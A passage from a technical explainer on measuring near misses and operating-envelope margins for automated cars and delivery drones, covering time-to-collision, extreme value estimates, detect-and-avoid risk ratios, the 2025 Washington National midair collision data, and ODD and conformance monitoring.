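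The last step is to divide by exposure, which gives an overall rate of 975 near misses per million miles. As with late detections, a rate per encounter is a better measure of the driving. If 300 of the near misses happened on unprotected left turns, and the fleet made 60,000 such turns, the rate was 5 per 1,000 turns.

### Encounters the car created and encounters it responded to

A cautious automated car can have many low TTC values that its own driving did not cause. Suppose it is travelling at 30 m/s on a freeway, 60 metres behind another vehicle. A driver going 5 m/s slower cuts in 10 metres ahead of it, and TTC drops to 2 seconds. A tailgating human would have left no room for the manoeuvre. Keeping a safe distance can therefore raise the number of near misses, which is a reason to separate them by who created them. RAND's researchers wanted any measure of roadmanship to make this distinction.

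To determine who created a conflict, an analyst can look for a change of speed or direction in the few seconds before the measure first crossed its threshold. The analyst can then replay the recording without one party's change to test whether that change created the conflict. In the freeway example, the other driver created the conflict, because it disappears if that driver stays in lane but remains if the automated car continues as before. When two cars move into the same empty lane from opposite sides, removing either lane change prevents the conflict, so the record should list both cars as contributors.

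Analysts who use replay to assign responsibility for a near miss also have to check right of way and following distance, and they need a category for shared responsibility. For example, if an automated car brakes sharply for a plastic bag and the car behind nearly hits it, the conflict disappears in the replay only when the automated car does not brake, but the driver behind may also have been following too closely.

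The operator should track how often the automated car creates an encounter. For encounters the car responds to, frequency matters less than the quality of the response, measured by how soon the car reacted, the highest DRAC it reached and the smallest gap it left. Suppose a fleet has 400 near misses in 100,000 miles, 60 of them created by its own cars. After a software release, it again has 400 over the same distance, but its own cars created 90. The combined rate would not show this 50% increase in the near misses that the developer controls.

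Near misses caused by other road users still deserve attention. If drivers cut in front of the automated car three times as often as in front of human-driven cars on the same road, its slow speed or the long gaps it leaves may be provoking them. Operators also have an interest in blaming other people, so someone outside the development team should classify the cause of at least a sample of near misses.

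### Estimating crashes with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate how many crashes to expect from near misses without waiting for crashes to happen. Engineers use the same branch of statistics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

The analyst divides the driving into blocks, such as hours or single encounters, and keeps the lowest TTC in each. Putting a minus sign in front makes the most dangerous values the largest, so −0.5 is worse than −1.5 and zero means contact. The analyst then fits a generalized extreme value distribution to these block maxima:

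G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

Here G(x) is the chance that the worst value in a block does not exceed x. The location μ sets where the worst values tend to lie, the scale σ sets how widely they spread, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the chance of more extreme values falls. The estimated chance of a crash in one block is 1 − G(0).

Suppose the location is −1.5 and the scale is 0.3. Zero is then 1.5 ÷ 0.3 = 5 units of scale above the location. With a shape of −0.1, the expression in square brackets is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and raising it to the tenth power gives 0.00098, so the chance of a crash is about 0.001 per block. With a shape of 0, the formula becomes its limiting form, exp(−e^(−5)), and the chance is about 0.007. The change in shape alone makes the estimate about seven times as high.

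| Shape ξ | Chance of a crash per block | Expected crashes in 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 0 | 0.007 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 172 |
| 0.2 | 0.031 | 308 |

The distribution has an upper limit if its shape parameter is negative and no limit if it is positive. At −0.2 the limit is exactly zero, so a crash is impossible under the model. The curves for these different shapes can look much alike over the range of observed near misses, and the data contain few values near zero to show which one is right.

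Estimates of the shape can be very uncertain, even in published work. In *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, Anis, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed trajectories from Waymo's public dataset at two sites each in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They treated each pair of vehicles in conflict as a block, giving between 45 and 108 blocks per site. In their simplest model for San Francisco, fitted to 153 blocks, the estimated shape was 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.08. If the shape of −0.1 in the worked example were equally uncertain, its 95% range would run from about −0.26 to 0.06. The estimated chance of a crash would then range from zero to a little over 1 in 100, even if the location and scale were known perfectly.

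That San Francisco model's published parameters also imply a 3.4% chance of a crash per conflict, or about five crashes among the 153 conflicts, which is hard to believe for ordinary city traffic. The best-fitting version, which accounts for the vehicles' speeds and accelerations, still has positive shape parameters of 0.56 at one site and 0.22 at the other.

In Miami, Anis, Zhou and Lord found negative shape parameters, with an average of −0.68 in their preferred model for conflicts between vehicles at intersections. The model's average intercepts imply that TTC cannot fall below about 1.1 seconds under baseline conditions, so the model allows a crash only when other variables, such as closing speed, shift the distribution towards zero. The two studies differ in their roads, sampling and representation of a vehicle's outline, any of which might explain the opposite signs. The Miami researchers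 describe their result as a model-based measure of risk, not a prediction of crash numbers.

The analyst can instead keep every conflict beyond a chosen threshold, without dividing the data into blocks, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to those values. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies this peaks-over-threshold method to conflicts from simulated traffic. The method uses more of the data, but the estimate can depend heavily on the threshold, and the analyst must avoid counting one long encounter many times. The central weakness remains because this method also has a shape parameter.

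The method assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. But in most recorded near misses, somebody noticed the danger and responded. An automated car that never detects a cyclist may go from no recorded conflict to a crash, as with the perception failures that TRL's leading measures could not catch. A curve fitted to successful responses cannot estimate how often that will happen, even with more data.

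Extreme value estimates are therefore more useful for comparing sites or months using the same method than for stating a crash rate in a safety case. An operator that does state a crash rate this way should give its uncertainty range and show how the estimate changes with different blocks or thresholds.

### Evidence that near misses predict crashes

The best-known evidence comes from human drivers. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study (Dingus et al., 2006) used cameras and sensors to record about a year of everyday driving in 100 cars in the Washington, D.C. area. Over about 2 million miles, it identified 69 crashes with complete data and 761 near-crashes, in which someone had to brake or swerve hard to avoid a collision. There were about 11 near-crashes for every crash, although many of the crashes were minor bumps.

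In 2010, Feng Guo and colleagues used these data to test whether near-crashes could stand in for crashes, which they judged by whether the two had similar causes and strongly related frequencies. They found a strong relationship between the frequencies and no evidence that the causes differed, but using near-crashes tended to underestimate how much a given factor raised the risk of a crash. This supports using near-crashes to study human drivers when crashes are too few, but the ratio of 11 to 1 may not hold for a machine that reacts at a different speed and fails in different ways.

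*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study that Guo also co-wrote, compared hard braking on road segments with ten years of police-reported crashes. It covered about 100,000 segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia, using hard braking detected through Google's Android Auto. Segments with more hard braking per mile had higher crash rates, even after the researchers controlled for road type, ramps and the number of lanes. One freeway merge in the San Francisco Bay Area had more than 80 crashes in ten years and over 70 times the average hard-braking rate on California freeways.

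Hard-braking events were also recorded on 18 times as many road segments as crashes were, which makes them attractive for finding dangerous roads quickly. But the link between hard braking and crashes was much stronger in Virginia than in California. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the researchers used natural logarithms, a segment with twice the braking rate would have a crash rate about 17% higher in Virginia but only 1.4% higher in California. Both results are statistically significant, largely because the samples are so big, but the California effect is too small to be much use on its own.

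Timing further limits the conclusion, because the braking data came from recent months and the crashes from the preceding years. The supposed leading indicator was therefore measured after the harm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can reflect only features that stay fairly stable, such as road layout and local driving habits. It shows that places with more hard braking tend to have more crashes, but not that crashes rise after hard braking rises, which is the evidence a monitoring programme needs.

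The extreme value studies offer less support than their accuracy figures suggest. In Miami, Anis and colleagues fitted their model to 70% of the encounters and tested how well it identified severe near misses among the rest. It scored between 0.75 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, its inputs included the distance between the vehicles and their relative speed around the time of the lowest TTC. Since TTC is roughly distance divided by closing speed, part of the score comes from this overlap rather than from predictive ability. The model also predicted too many events at the most severe thresholds, those closest to a crash. The researchers could not check it against actual crashes because the crash records gave imprecise locations.

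Although automated vehicles recorded the trajectories, these studies are mainly about the traffic around them. The studies cover conflicts between any vehicles the sensors could see, including pairs of human-driven cars, so the automated car was often not involved in the conflict it recorded. They exclude pedestrians and cyclists. The recordings date from 2019 and 2021, and the Miami set was selected to favour unusual and busy situations, so it is unsuitable for estimating how often near misses happen in normal driving.

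None of these studies tests whether a driverless fleet or software release with more near misses goes on to have more crashes. The evidence supports using near misses to find dangerous places and, to some extent, risky human drivers, but applying that evidence to automated driving systems is an inference. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviewed methods for reducing the test driving needed to validate driver assistance and automated driving. It found gaps or other serious shortcomings in all of them, and no method that could fully replace road testing.

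A large operator could use its own records to test whether near misses predict crashes. At Waymo's reported mileage and injury-crash rate, a fleet would have about 280 injury crashes in two years. The operator could define a near miss in advance, calculate the near-miss rate for each city and month, and compare it with injury crashes in the following month. Suppose the crash rate were 50% higher in the half of the driving that followed months with high near-miss rates. That half would have about 168 crashes and the other half 112, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. The operator would have to compare months within each city, because differences between cities would show only that some places are more dangerous than others. It should also analyze near misses that its cars created separately from those they responded to, since only one of the two kinds might predict crashes.

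## Measuring near misses in the air

Whether an encounter between aircraft counts as a near miss depends on distance, speed and direction, as it does for cars, but aircraft can also pass above or below each other. Aviation authorities and standards bodies have named several degrees of closeness, each with its own thresholds, and an operator can count events at each degree.

### From loss of separation to collision

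The mildest event is a loss of separation. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, typically 3 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 ft vertically near a large airport. Two aircraft that are closer than both limits have lost separation, although they may be in little danger of colliding.

Loss of "well clear" is more serious. American rules have long required pilots to keep well clear of other aircraft without specifying a distance, because a pilot could judge it by eye. An aircraft with nobody on board needs a numerical definition, so its detect-and-avoid system, which finds other aircraft and steers away from them, is designed to keep it outside a defined boundary. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) treats such systems as the third and last layer of protection, used when advance planning and separation have failed.

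A collision-avoidance advisory is a warning from onboard equipment. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which issues two kinds of advisory. A traffic advisory alerts the pilots to another aircraft nearby. A resolution advisory gives them a maneuver to avoid it, such as a climb or descent.

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) traces these dimensions to a 1969 study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which used about 4,500 near misses reported by pilots, who estimated the distances themselves. The definition suits crewed aircraft but exaggerates the danger between two small drones. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that it remains popular partly because a simulator can treat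 each aircraft as a point.

| Aircraft | Loss of well clear | Near mid-air collision |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed | Pilot's judgement | 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically |
| Large unmanned | 4,000 ft horizontally, 450 ft vertically and 35 seconds | Same |
| Small drone meeting a crewed aircraft | 2,000 ft horizontally and 250 ft vertically | Usually the same, though researchers have proposed smaller volumes |

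The values for large unmanned aircraft come from DO-365, a standard the American body RTCA first issued in 2017. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025) gives them for en route encounters with aircraft that can be tracked electronically. The distances for small drones correspond to the 2020 edition of F3442, a standard from ASTM International. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), covers small drones meeting crewed aircraft, mostly at low altitude. Under its work plan, the next edition, ASTM's *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements*, will include guidance on "new probabilistic definitions" of loss of well clear and of a stand-in for collision. An operator should record which edition it used, because counts based on fixed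 distances may not match counts under the newer definitions.

Events do not always pass through these levels in order. A controller may let one pilot keep clear of another aircraft by sight, and the two can then fly very close without this counting as a loss of separation. TCAS issues no resolution advisories near the ground. A programme that counts events at only one level can miss a danger that would be obvious at another.

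### Why time matters as well as distance

Distance alone is as poor a guide in the air as on the road, but dividing it by the closing speed, as time to collision does, works badly when two aircraft converge slowly. Suppose they are 4,500 ft apart on nearly parallel courses and closing at 50 ft a second. The simple calculation gives 90 seconds, but a slight turn by either could bring them together much sooner. The RTCA standard therefore uses a modified time, often called modified tau:

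modified tau = (*r*² − *D*²) ÷ (*r* × closing speed)

Here *r* is the horizontal distance between the aircraft and *D* is a protected distance of 4,000 ft. For the slow pair, modified tau is about 19 seconds. For a pair 20,000 ft apart and closing at 500 ft a second, it is 38 seconds, just under the simple figure of 40. Once the aircraft are within 4,000 ft of each other, the standard sets modified tau to zero.

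A large unmanned aircraft loses well clear only when modified tau is 35 seconds or less, the vertical gap is 450 ft or less, and the two aircraft are on course to pass within 4,000 ft of each other horizontally. The last condition excludes a fast aircraft that will pass two miles to one side.

Projecting the miss distance means assuming that both aircraft hold their speed and course. This assumption is less reliable at the heights where delivery drones fly, because patrol helicopters and paramotors turn more often than aircraft cruising at altitude, according to *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon's drone-delivery business.

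### The risk ratio of a detect-and-avoid system

The usual measure of how well a system prevents near misses is its risk ratio:

risk ratio = chance of a near mid-air collision with the system ÷ chance without it

A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 means it causes more near mid-air collisions than it prevents. ASTM's 2020 standard set a limit of 0.30 for a drone meeting a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position, so the system had to prevent at least 70% of the near mid-air collisions that would have happened without it.

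Callari and colleagues simulated 10,000 encounters between an Amazon MK30 delivery drone and a helicopter, aeroplane, ultralight or hot-air balloon. They ran each encounter twice with the same paths, once with the drone ignoring the other aircraft and once with it trying to avoid a collision. The drone had 980 collisions when it took no action and 34 under the better of two steering policies, a risk ratio of 34 ÷ 980, or 3.5%. Of those 34 collisions, 25 also happened when the drone took no action, and the manoeuvre caused the other 9.

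That 3.5% is not comparable with ASTM's limit because the collision volumes differ. For everything except balloons, Callari and colleagues counted a collision when the other aircraft entered a cylinder 7 metres in radius and 7 metres high around the drone. The standard near mid-air collision volume is about 4,000 times as large, so a sidestep of 30 metres may clear the small cylinder but not the large one.

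The ratio also depends heavily on the mix of traffic. Balloons accounted for 566 of the 980 collisions without avoidance, and the drone avoided all but one of those. When balloons are excluded, avoidance reduces collisions from 414 to 33, a ratio of 8.0%. This is more than double the ratio for all traffic, even though the drone and its software are the same. For aeroplanes alone, the ratio is 10.2%. An operator near a gliding club or a hospital heliport therefore needs the ratio for the traffic it will meet.

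The ratio also depends on how much room the drone has to manoeuvre. The 3.5% figure is for a drone that can move 30 metres in any direction from its path. When the researchers halved the vertical room to 15 metres, the ratio rose to 12.7%, because the policy usually steered the drone up or down. The rival policy, which had done worse before, did better than the first policy under this tighter limit, at 8.8%.

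Developers can check some of these assumptions with flight tests. A test guide from ASTM (2026) calls for them to verify their models against test flights before running large numbers of simulations. This should catch an optimistic model of the camera or the drone's turning speed. But a few test flights cannot show whether the simulated traffic resembles a year of traffic over a particular suburb.

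Once the drone is in service, its avoidance system is always on, so the operator cannot observe what would have happened without it. The operator can instead replay recorded encounters in a simulator with the avoidance manoeuvre removed, and compare the speeds, angles and aircraft types in those encounters with those in the original model. If a third of real encounters involve helicopters flying slower than any in the model, for example, the approved risk ratio may no longer apply.

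Even an accurate risk ratio doesn't measure how often encounters happen. Suppose a drone fleet would have 2 near mid-air collisions per 100,000 flight hours without its collision avoidance system. With the system, at a risk ratio of 0.30, it would have 0.6. If a new route past a heliport raises the rate without the system to 6, the rate with it triples to 1.8, although the risk ratio has not changed. A monitoring programme therefore needs to track both the risk ratio and the encounter rate.

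The strictness of the limit is also disputed. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) estimates a risk ratio between 0.004 and 0.24 for crewed aircraft whose pilots look out for each other. ASTM's limit of 0.30 is looser than even the worst of those values. The study nevertheless concludes that a drone meeting the limit would be at least as safe, because a near mid-air collision with something so small is less likely to end in contact. That seems reasonable for a single encounter, but it would not protect the public from a large fleet with many more encounters. ASTM's work plan includes a review of the study and the risk ratios.

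### The Washington National collision

On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet was about to land on runway 33, and the helicopter was following a charted route along the Potomac River. The accident is a good test of near-miss data because several organisations had been recording close encounters near the airport for years. Both aircraft were crewed, so the accident provides no direct evidence about autonomous aircraft.

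The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, assembled those records afterwards. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), its final report, gives these counts for the area around the airport:

| Event | Period | Count | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner and helicopter within 1 nautical mile laterally and 400 ft vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 390 |
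| Within 600 ft laterally and 400 ft vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 210 | 5.4 |
| Within 1,500 ft laterally and 200 ft vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 85 | 2.2 |
| Traffic advisories caused by helicopters | 2021–2024 | 5,328 | 111 |
| Resolution advisories caused by helicopters | 2021–2024 | 78 | 1.6 |
| Airline pilots' reports of close calls with helicopters | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | 1.5 |

The final report confirms two figures that became well known in March 2025: 15,214 close encounters and 85 more serious ones, during a period with 944,179 commercial operations (take-offs and landings). The 15,214 encounters equal 1.6% of operations. The report gives the rate for the 85 more serious ones as 0.004%, but 85 divided by 944,179 is 0.009%, or about 1 in 11,000. The number of pilot reports is also 85, but that is a separate count.

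The 15,214 figure overstates the danger because it includes encounters at up to a nautical mile (about 6,000 ft), and helicopters could legally pass that close to an airliner if their pilots had it in sight. The radar data do not show when they did. The 85 closer encounters are better evidence of danger, although the separation limits used to count them are still wider than those for a near mid-air collision. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), the NTSB's presentation on the safety data, notes that early and later estimates of close encounters conflicted and that the term had no standard definition.

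Resolution advisories made the airport look safer than it was. TCAS does not issue them below 900 ft, so they could not record near misses where the two routes crossed, and the collision happened at around 300 ft. Between February 2020 and February 2025 there were 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights near the airport, against a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. TCAS issues traffic advisories at lower altitudes, and the jet's crew received one about 20 seconds before impact. But about half of the airliners using the airport did not save traffic advisories to the data their airlines reviewed, so the count of 5,328 is probably far too low.

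Voluntary reports missed many encounters as well. A separate radar analysis found that airliners and helicopters on the two river routes came within 500 ft of each other an average of 5.6 times a month, or about 67 times a year. Airline pilots filed about 18 close-call reports a year. Even if every report concerned one of those encounters, pilots reported only about a quarter of them. Some pilots probably never knew how close the helicopter was, and others may have had it in sight and seen nothing to report. The Army's reporting system had no reports of near misses in the area.

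These counts were good enough to show where the danger was. All 85 of the closer encounters occurred while the airliner was arriving, and some pilot reports described evasive manoeuvres on the approach to runway 33. The counts were much less useful for showing that the airport was unusually dangerous, because nobody had comparable counts for other airports. The monthly averages also cannot show whether the risk was rising, and anyone waiting for a sudden increase might not have acted before the collision.

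The charts alone would have revealed the problem. A helicopter at its maximum permitted height of 200 ft over the river's east bank would pass only about 75 ft below an aeroplane on the normal descent to runway 33, so two crews could follow their instructions and still come within the vertical limit for a near mid-air collision. Of 523 helicopter flights through that part of the route in the 13 months to 30 January 2025, 260 exceeded the height limit at least once. These departures from the assigned flight volume were themselves a warning.

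The FAA had much of this information but made little use of it. Its radar analysis system could have tracked close encounters and helicopters flying too high, but the agency had not used it for either purpose. Another system automatically flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and the people who reviewed them classified none as near mid-air collisions. Pilots and controllers were reporting close calls throughout that period. The FAA's definition for incident reports includes any encounter closer than 500 ft and any that a pilot calls a collision hazard. The NTSB found that the reviewers relied on subjective judgement and mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule.

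Staff at the airport's control tower did better with less data, using incident reports to identify trouble spots, including one where the collision later happened. They proposed changes to the helicopter charts, but the FAA's air traffic organisation resisted and the changes did not go ahead. The airline had no access to the radar data and found no increased risk of collision with helicopters. Many helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft were triggering advisories in airliners, and one changed its procedures once it found out.

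The NTSB's finding of probable cause includes the FAA's failure to regularly review its helicopter routes and the available data. The board recommended an objective definition of a close encounter, a public database of such encounters and prompt notice to everyone involved in one. These changes would make the data easier to use, but none of the counts was a safety performance indicator, because no one had tied any of them to a claim. If the FAA had claimed that airliners and helicopters on the river routes came within 500 ft of each other less than once a month, an average of 5.6 would have disproved the claim.

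### What is known about drones

Information about near misses between drones and crewed aircraft comes mainly from sightings. US controllers have to report unauthorised or unsafe drone activity, and pilots are their main source. A pilot passing a small object at 60 metres a second has little time to judge its size or distance, and the object may be a bird or a balloon. Pilots also can't report drones they never see. Reported sightings are a poor basis for a near-miss rate because, like public complaints about robotaxis, they rise with the number of observers and with news coverage.

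An instrumented encounter is much better evidence because the positions of both aircraft are recorded. An operator can calculate the closest distance, check whether the drone lost well clear, and work out the number of such losses per flight hour. But delivery companies and operators of large unmanned aircraft seem to publish few of these rates. Callari and colleagues' figures show how the MK30's avoidance software performs in simulation, not how often the drone meets other aircraft on its delivery routes.

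Encounters with aircraft that don't broadcast their position are the hardest to count. Many aircraft carry ADS-B Out, equipment that regularly transmits their location, and a drone can receive this signal from far away. The drone has to find the rest with its own sensors, which Callari and colleagues say small drones can do reliably only at distances under a kilometre. If a drone detects a helicopter at 800 metres and they are closing at 80 metres a second, it has 10 seconds to respond. At 400 metres it has 5 seconds, and it needs several of those to move a few tens of metres off its path.

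The distance at which a drone first detects an aircraft is therefore a useful leading indicator, and the operator can measure it with ADS-B. Suppose the fleet loses well clear with 40 broadcasting aircraft in a year, and a review shows that its cameras, working without the broadcast signal, detected 30 of them in time. The cameras also detected 12 aircraft that were not broadcasting. If they detected the same 75% of those, there were about 16 such encounters, for a total of 56 rather than the 40 counted from broadcasts alone. The real number is probably higher, since many of the aircraft without ADS-B are ultralights and paramotors, which are harder to see.

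The FAA's proposed rule for drones flying beyond their operator's sight, known as Part 108, could make these encounters more important. The version published in August 2025 would generally give drones the right of way over crewed aircraft. *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (Ray, 2026) lists exceptions for crewed aircraft that are broadcasting their position, taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, flying in the controlled airspace around major airports, or flying over the most densely populated areas. Otherwise, the pilot of an aircraft without a transmitter would have to give way to a drone that may be too small to see in time. More than half of the comments submitted in the original comment period concerned right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*.

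The rule was still not final on 3 December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing it since 10 July and that the FAA had until 7 December to issue it. A senior Transportation Department official had said in July that the final text would be close to the public version.

FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that the rule will cover information-sharing and record-keeping. To calculate a near-miss rate, regulators would need operators to report every loss of well clear, including those with no damage or injury, along with flight hours and how the drone detected the other aircraft.

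## Departures from the operating envelope

Helicopters that flew above their height limit near Washington National left their operating envelope whether or not an airliner was nearby. Because an operator can count these departures even when there is no other traffic, they are likely to give an earlier signal than near misses, although many are harmless.

### Three different limits

The ODD of a driving system, the physical flight envelope of an aircraft and the route or airspace volume assigned to a trip are separate limits, and a vehicle can exceed one while staying within another. For example, a drone that the wind has pushed into the next corridor may still be flying at a safe speed, and a robotaxi in fog too thick for its ODD may still be on a street where its permit allows it to drive.

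| Limit | Where the operator writes it down | What checks it | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | Permit application and safety case | Maps, weather data, the car's own sensors | Driving itself on a road, or in conditions, outside the stated limits |
| Flight envelope | Aircraft's flight manual | Airspeed and attitude sensors, battery monitor, wind estimate | Flying too slowly, banking too steeply, exceeding the wind limit or using the battery reserve |
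| Assigned route or volume | Flight authorisation or shared flight plan | Satellite position and a clock | Being outside the volume, or in it at the wrong time, by more than the plan allows |

A company that wants to deploy driverless cars in California has to identify their operational design domain (ODD) and certify that it designed them to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. The California DMV also asks how the company identifies weather bad enough to require a stop, and how the system reacts if it is outside the ODD, which can happen if the certification doesn't hold. To monitor an ODD, the operator has to turn each condition into a number with a data source. For example, "no heavy fog" is too vague to check, so the operator could replace it with "visibility of at least 150 m, averaged over the last minute", which a car can check.

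The limits of a flight envelope depend on each other. A small fixed-wing drone might stall, or lose lift, below 15 m/s in straight, level flight. In a level turn, its wings must also supply the force that turns it, so at 45 degrees of bank the stall speed rises by 19%, to 17.8 m/s. A drone flying at 18 m/s therefore has a margin of 3 m/s in a straight line but only 0.2 m/s in the turn. A monitor that compares airspeed with a fixed limit of 15 m/s would miss this reduction in margin.

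The area or airspace assigned to a vehicle can change while the vehicle is using it. Since July 2026, robotaxi companies in California have had to direct their fleets to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an emergency official's message. In Europe, the companies that authorise drone flights must keep checking those flights against new airspace restrictions and nearby crewed aircraft, and may withdraw an authorisation during a flight. The operator should record whether the vehicle crossed the boundary or the boundary moved over the vehicle, because only the first suggests a fault in the driving or flying.

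### Why margin gives an earlier warning

A crossing shows that the vehicle has already left its envelope. Margin, the distance still left before the limit, can show that it is about to. If the quantity is changing steadily, the operator can convert margin into time:

time left = (present value − limit) ÷ rate of fall

Suppose a car's visibility limit is 150 m, and visibility is 300 m but falling by 10 m a minute. At that rate, it will reach the limit in 15 minutes, so the car should not start a 20-minute trip, even though it is now well inside its operational design domain. The forecast is uncertain, but even at 8 m a minute, visibility would reach the limit in less than 19 minutes, before the trip ended. The operator should also allow time for the car to find somewhere safe to stop.

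Wind can use up a drone's battery margin while still below the drone's wind limit. Suppose a drone flies at 20 m/s through the air and its battery lasts 900 seconds, including a 180-second reserve. It makes a delivery 6 km away with an 8 m/s wind behind it. The outward flight takes 214 seconds and the return 500, so it would land with 186 seconds left, just above the reserve. If the wind rises to 10 m/s as the drone turns back, the return takes 600 seconds and the drone lands with 86 seconds left. A monitor that only checked wind speed against a 12 m/s limit would have recorded a normal flight.

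Longoria, Wang and colleagues (2019) suggested expressing margin as a ratio in *Definitions, Verification, and Demonstration of Real-time Safety Metrics for Automated Driving Systems*, a research proposal from the University of Texas. They would divide a car's sideways acceleration in a lane change by the most that the road allows, and treat a value approaching 1 as a warning of a skid or rollover. The same ratio works in bends. A car taking a bend of 50 m radius at 12 m/s accelerates sideways at 2.9 m/s². If the dry road allows 7 m/s², the ratio is 0.41, and if rain halves the grip, it rises to 0.82 at the same speed. However, the car has to estimate the grip, and an estimate that is too high makes the margin look larger than it is.

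### How airlines monitor exceedances

The method comes from crewed aviation, where airlines call it flight data monitoring or, in the United States, flight operational quality assurance. A recorder stores airspeed, height, bank angle and many other values throughout the flight. Afterwards, software compares them with limits for each flight phase and marks every value beyond its limit as an exceedance. Analysts discard exceedances caused by faulty sensors and look for patterns in the rest across airports, procedures and aircraft types.

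Suppose an airline flags every approach more than 20 knots above the target speed at 500 ft. Its approaches average 6 knots above target, with a standard deviation of 5 knots. If the speeds follow a normal distribution, about 0.26% of approaches exceed the limit. A new procedure then raises the average to 10 knots above target, and the share rises almost ninefold, to 2.3%. Even so, the next 100 landings would include only two or three exceedances on average, and there is a 10% chance that they would include none. The average speed over those landings is a much clearer signal, because the procedure raises it by 4 knots, while chance typically moves it by about half a knot.

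A problem that affects only a few approaches may barely change the average, so the airline should also track the fastest 5%. It still needs to count exceedances, because they are the events closest to harm and are often worth investigating individually.

An automated car or drone can run the comparison while it is moving and respond at once, whereas an airline usually runs it after the flight has landed. A single exceedance also deserves more attention in an automated fleet, because every car running the same software is likely to make the same mistake in the same conditions, while an exceedance by one pilot may reflect that pilot's habits.

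### What to count

An operator can monitor its margins with four indicators. The numbers below are for an imaginary robotaxi fleet that drives 15,000 hours in a foggy month and has a visibility limit of 150 m.

| Indicator | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Time with less than 10 minutes of margin left | 900 minutes | 60 minutes per 1,000 hours |
| Exits from the ODD | 36 | 2.4 per 1,000 hours |
| Exits that the cars did not notice | 6 | 1 in 6 exits |
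| Trips begun with too little margin | 45 | 7.5% of the 600 trips begun in fog |

Trips begun with too little margin give the earliest warning. They are also the easiest to prevent, because the operator decides whether to dispatch a car before anyone gets in. Time near the limit should rise next if conditions worsen or the dispatch rule is too loose. Both measures depend on the weather, so the operator should also calculate them per hour of fog.

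The number of exits means little without their duration. Visibility hovering around a 150 m limit can cross it ten times in five minutes, so the operator might count a new exit only after the car has been back inside the envelope for a minute. The operator should also record the longest exit and how far beyond the limit the car went. Thirty-six exits of a few seconds suggest that the limit leaves too little room for fluctuation, while a single 11-minute exit suggests that a car kept driving when it should have stopped.

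To find exits that the cars did not detect, the operator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the software's assessment at the time. It can compare each trip with weather-station records, later map corrections and the reprocessed recordings used to find late detections. Undetected exits are the most important of the four indicators, because a car cannot respond to an exit it has not detected.

An operator can also reduce its count of exits by widening the ODD. If it lowers the visibility limit to 100 m, some of the 36 exits will count as normal driving, even though the fog is just as thick. As with any change of definition, the operator should recount the exits from earlier months under the new limit.

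### Conformance monitoring for drones

Conformance monitoring checks a drone's position against its plan. ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), usually known as F3548, specifies how service suppliers share with each other the plans they handle for different drone operators. A plan consists of one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time, so a drone can violate its plan by being in the right place too early or too late.

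The blocks of airspace planned for a flight have to be wide enough to contain the drone's normal errors. ASTM suggests combining the error in defining the path, the error in following it and the error in the drone's measured position. If these are 2, 6 and 5 m, adding them puts the edge 13 m from the centreline. If the errors are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 8 m. An operator that chooses wider blocks will record fewer exits without flying more accurately, but will also take up airspace that others could use. Charts of exits should therefore also show the size of the blocks.

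A drone typically has to stay inside its plan for at least 95% of its flight time, according to *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM*, a NASA study (Xue, Kuo and colleagues, 2025). A 20-minute flight could meet that minimum with one minute outside the plan, long enough for a drone at 15 m/s to cover 900 m. Sixty harmless one-second exits would produce the same percentage as one minute flown off course, which is why the standard also requires exits to be infrequent.

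Under F3548, a flight plan begins as accepted and becomes activated when the operator is ready to fly. The supplier marks the plan as nonconforming if the drone leaves its planned volume or if position reports stop for longer than a set time. In the second case, the drone may still be flying as planned. An operator should count these reporting gaps separately because they suggest a problem with the radio link rather than the navigation. A nonconforming drone can return to the activated state once it is back inside a plan that doesn't conflict with any other operator's.

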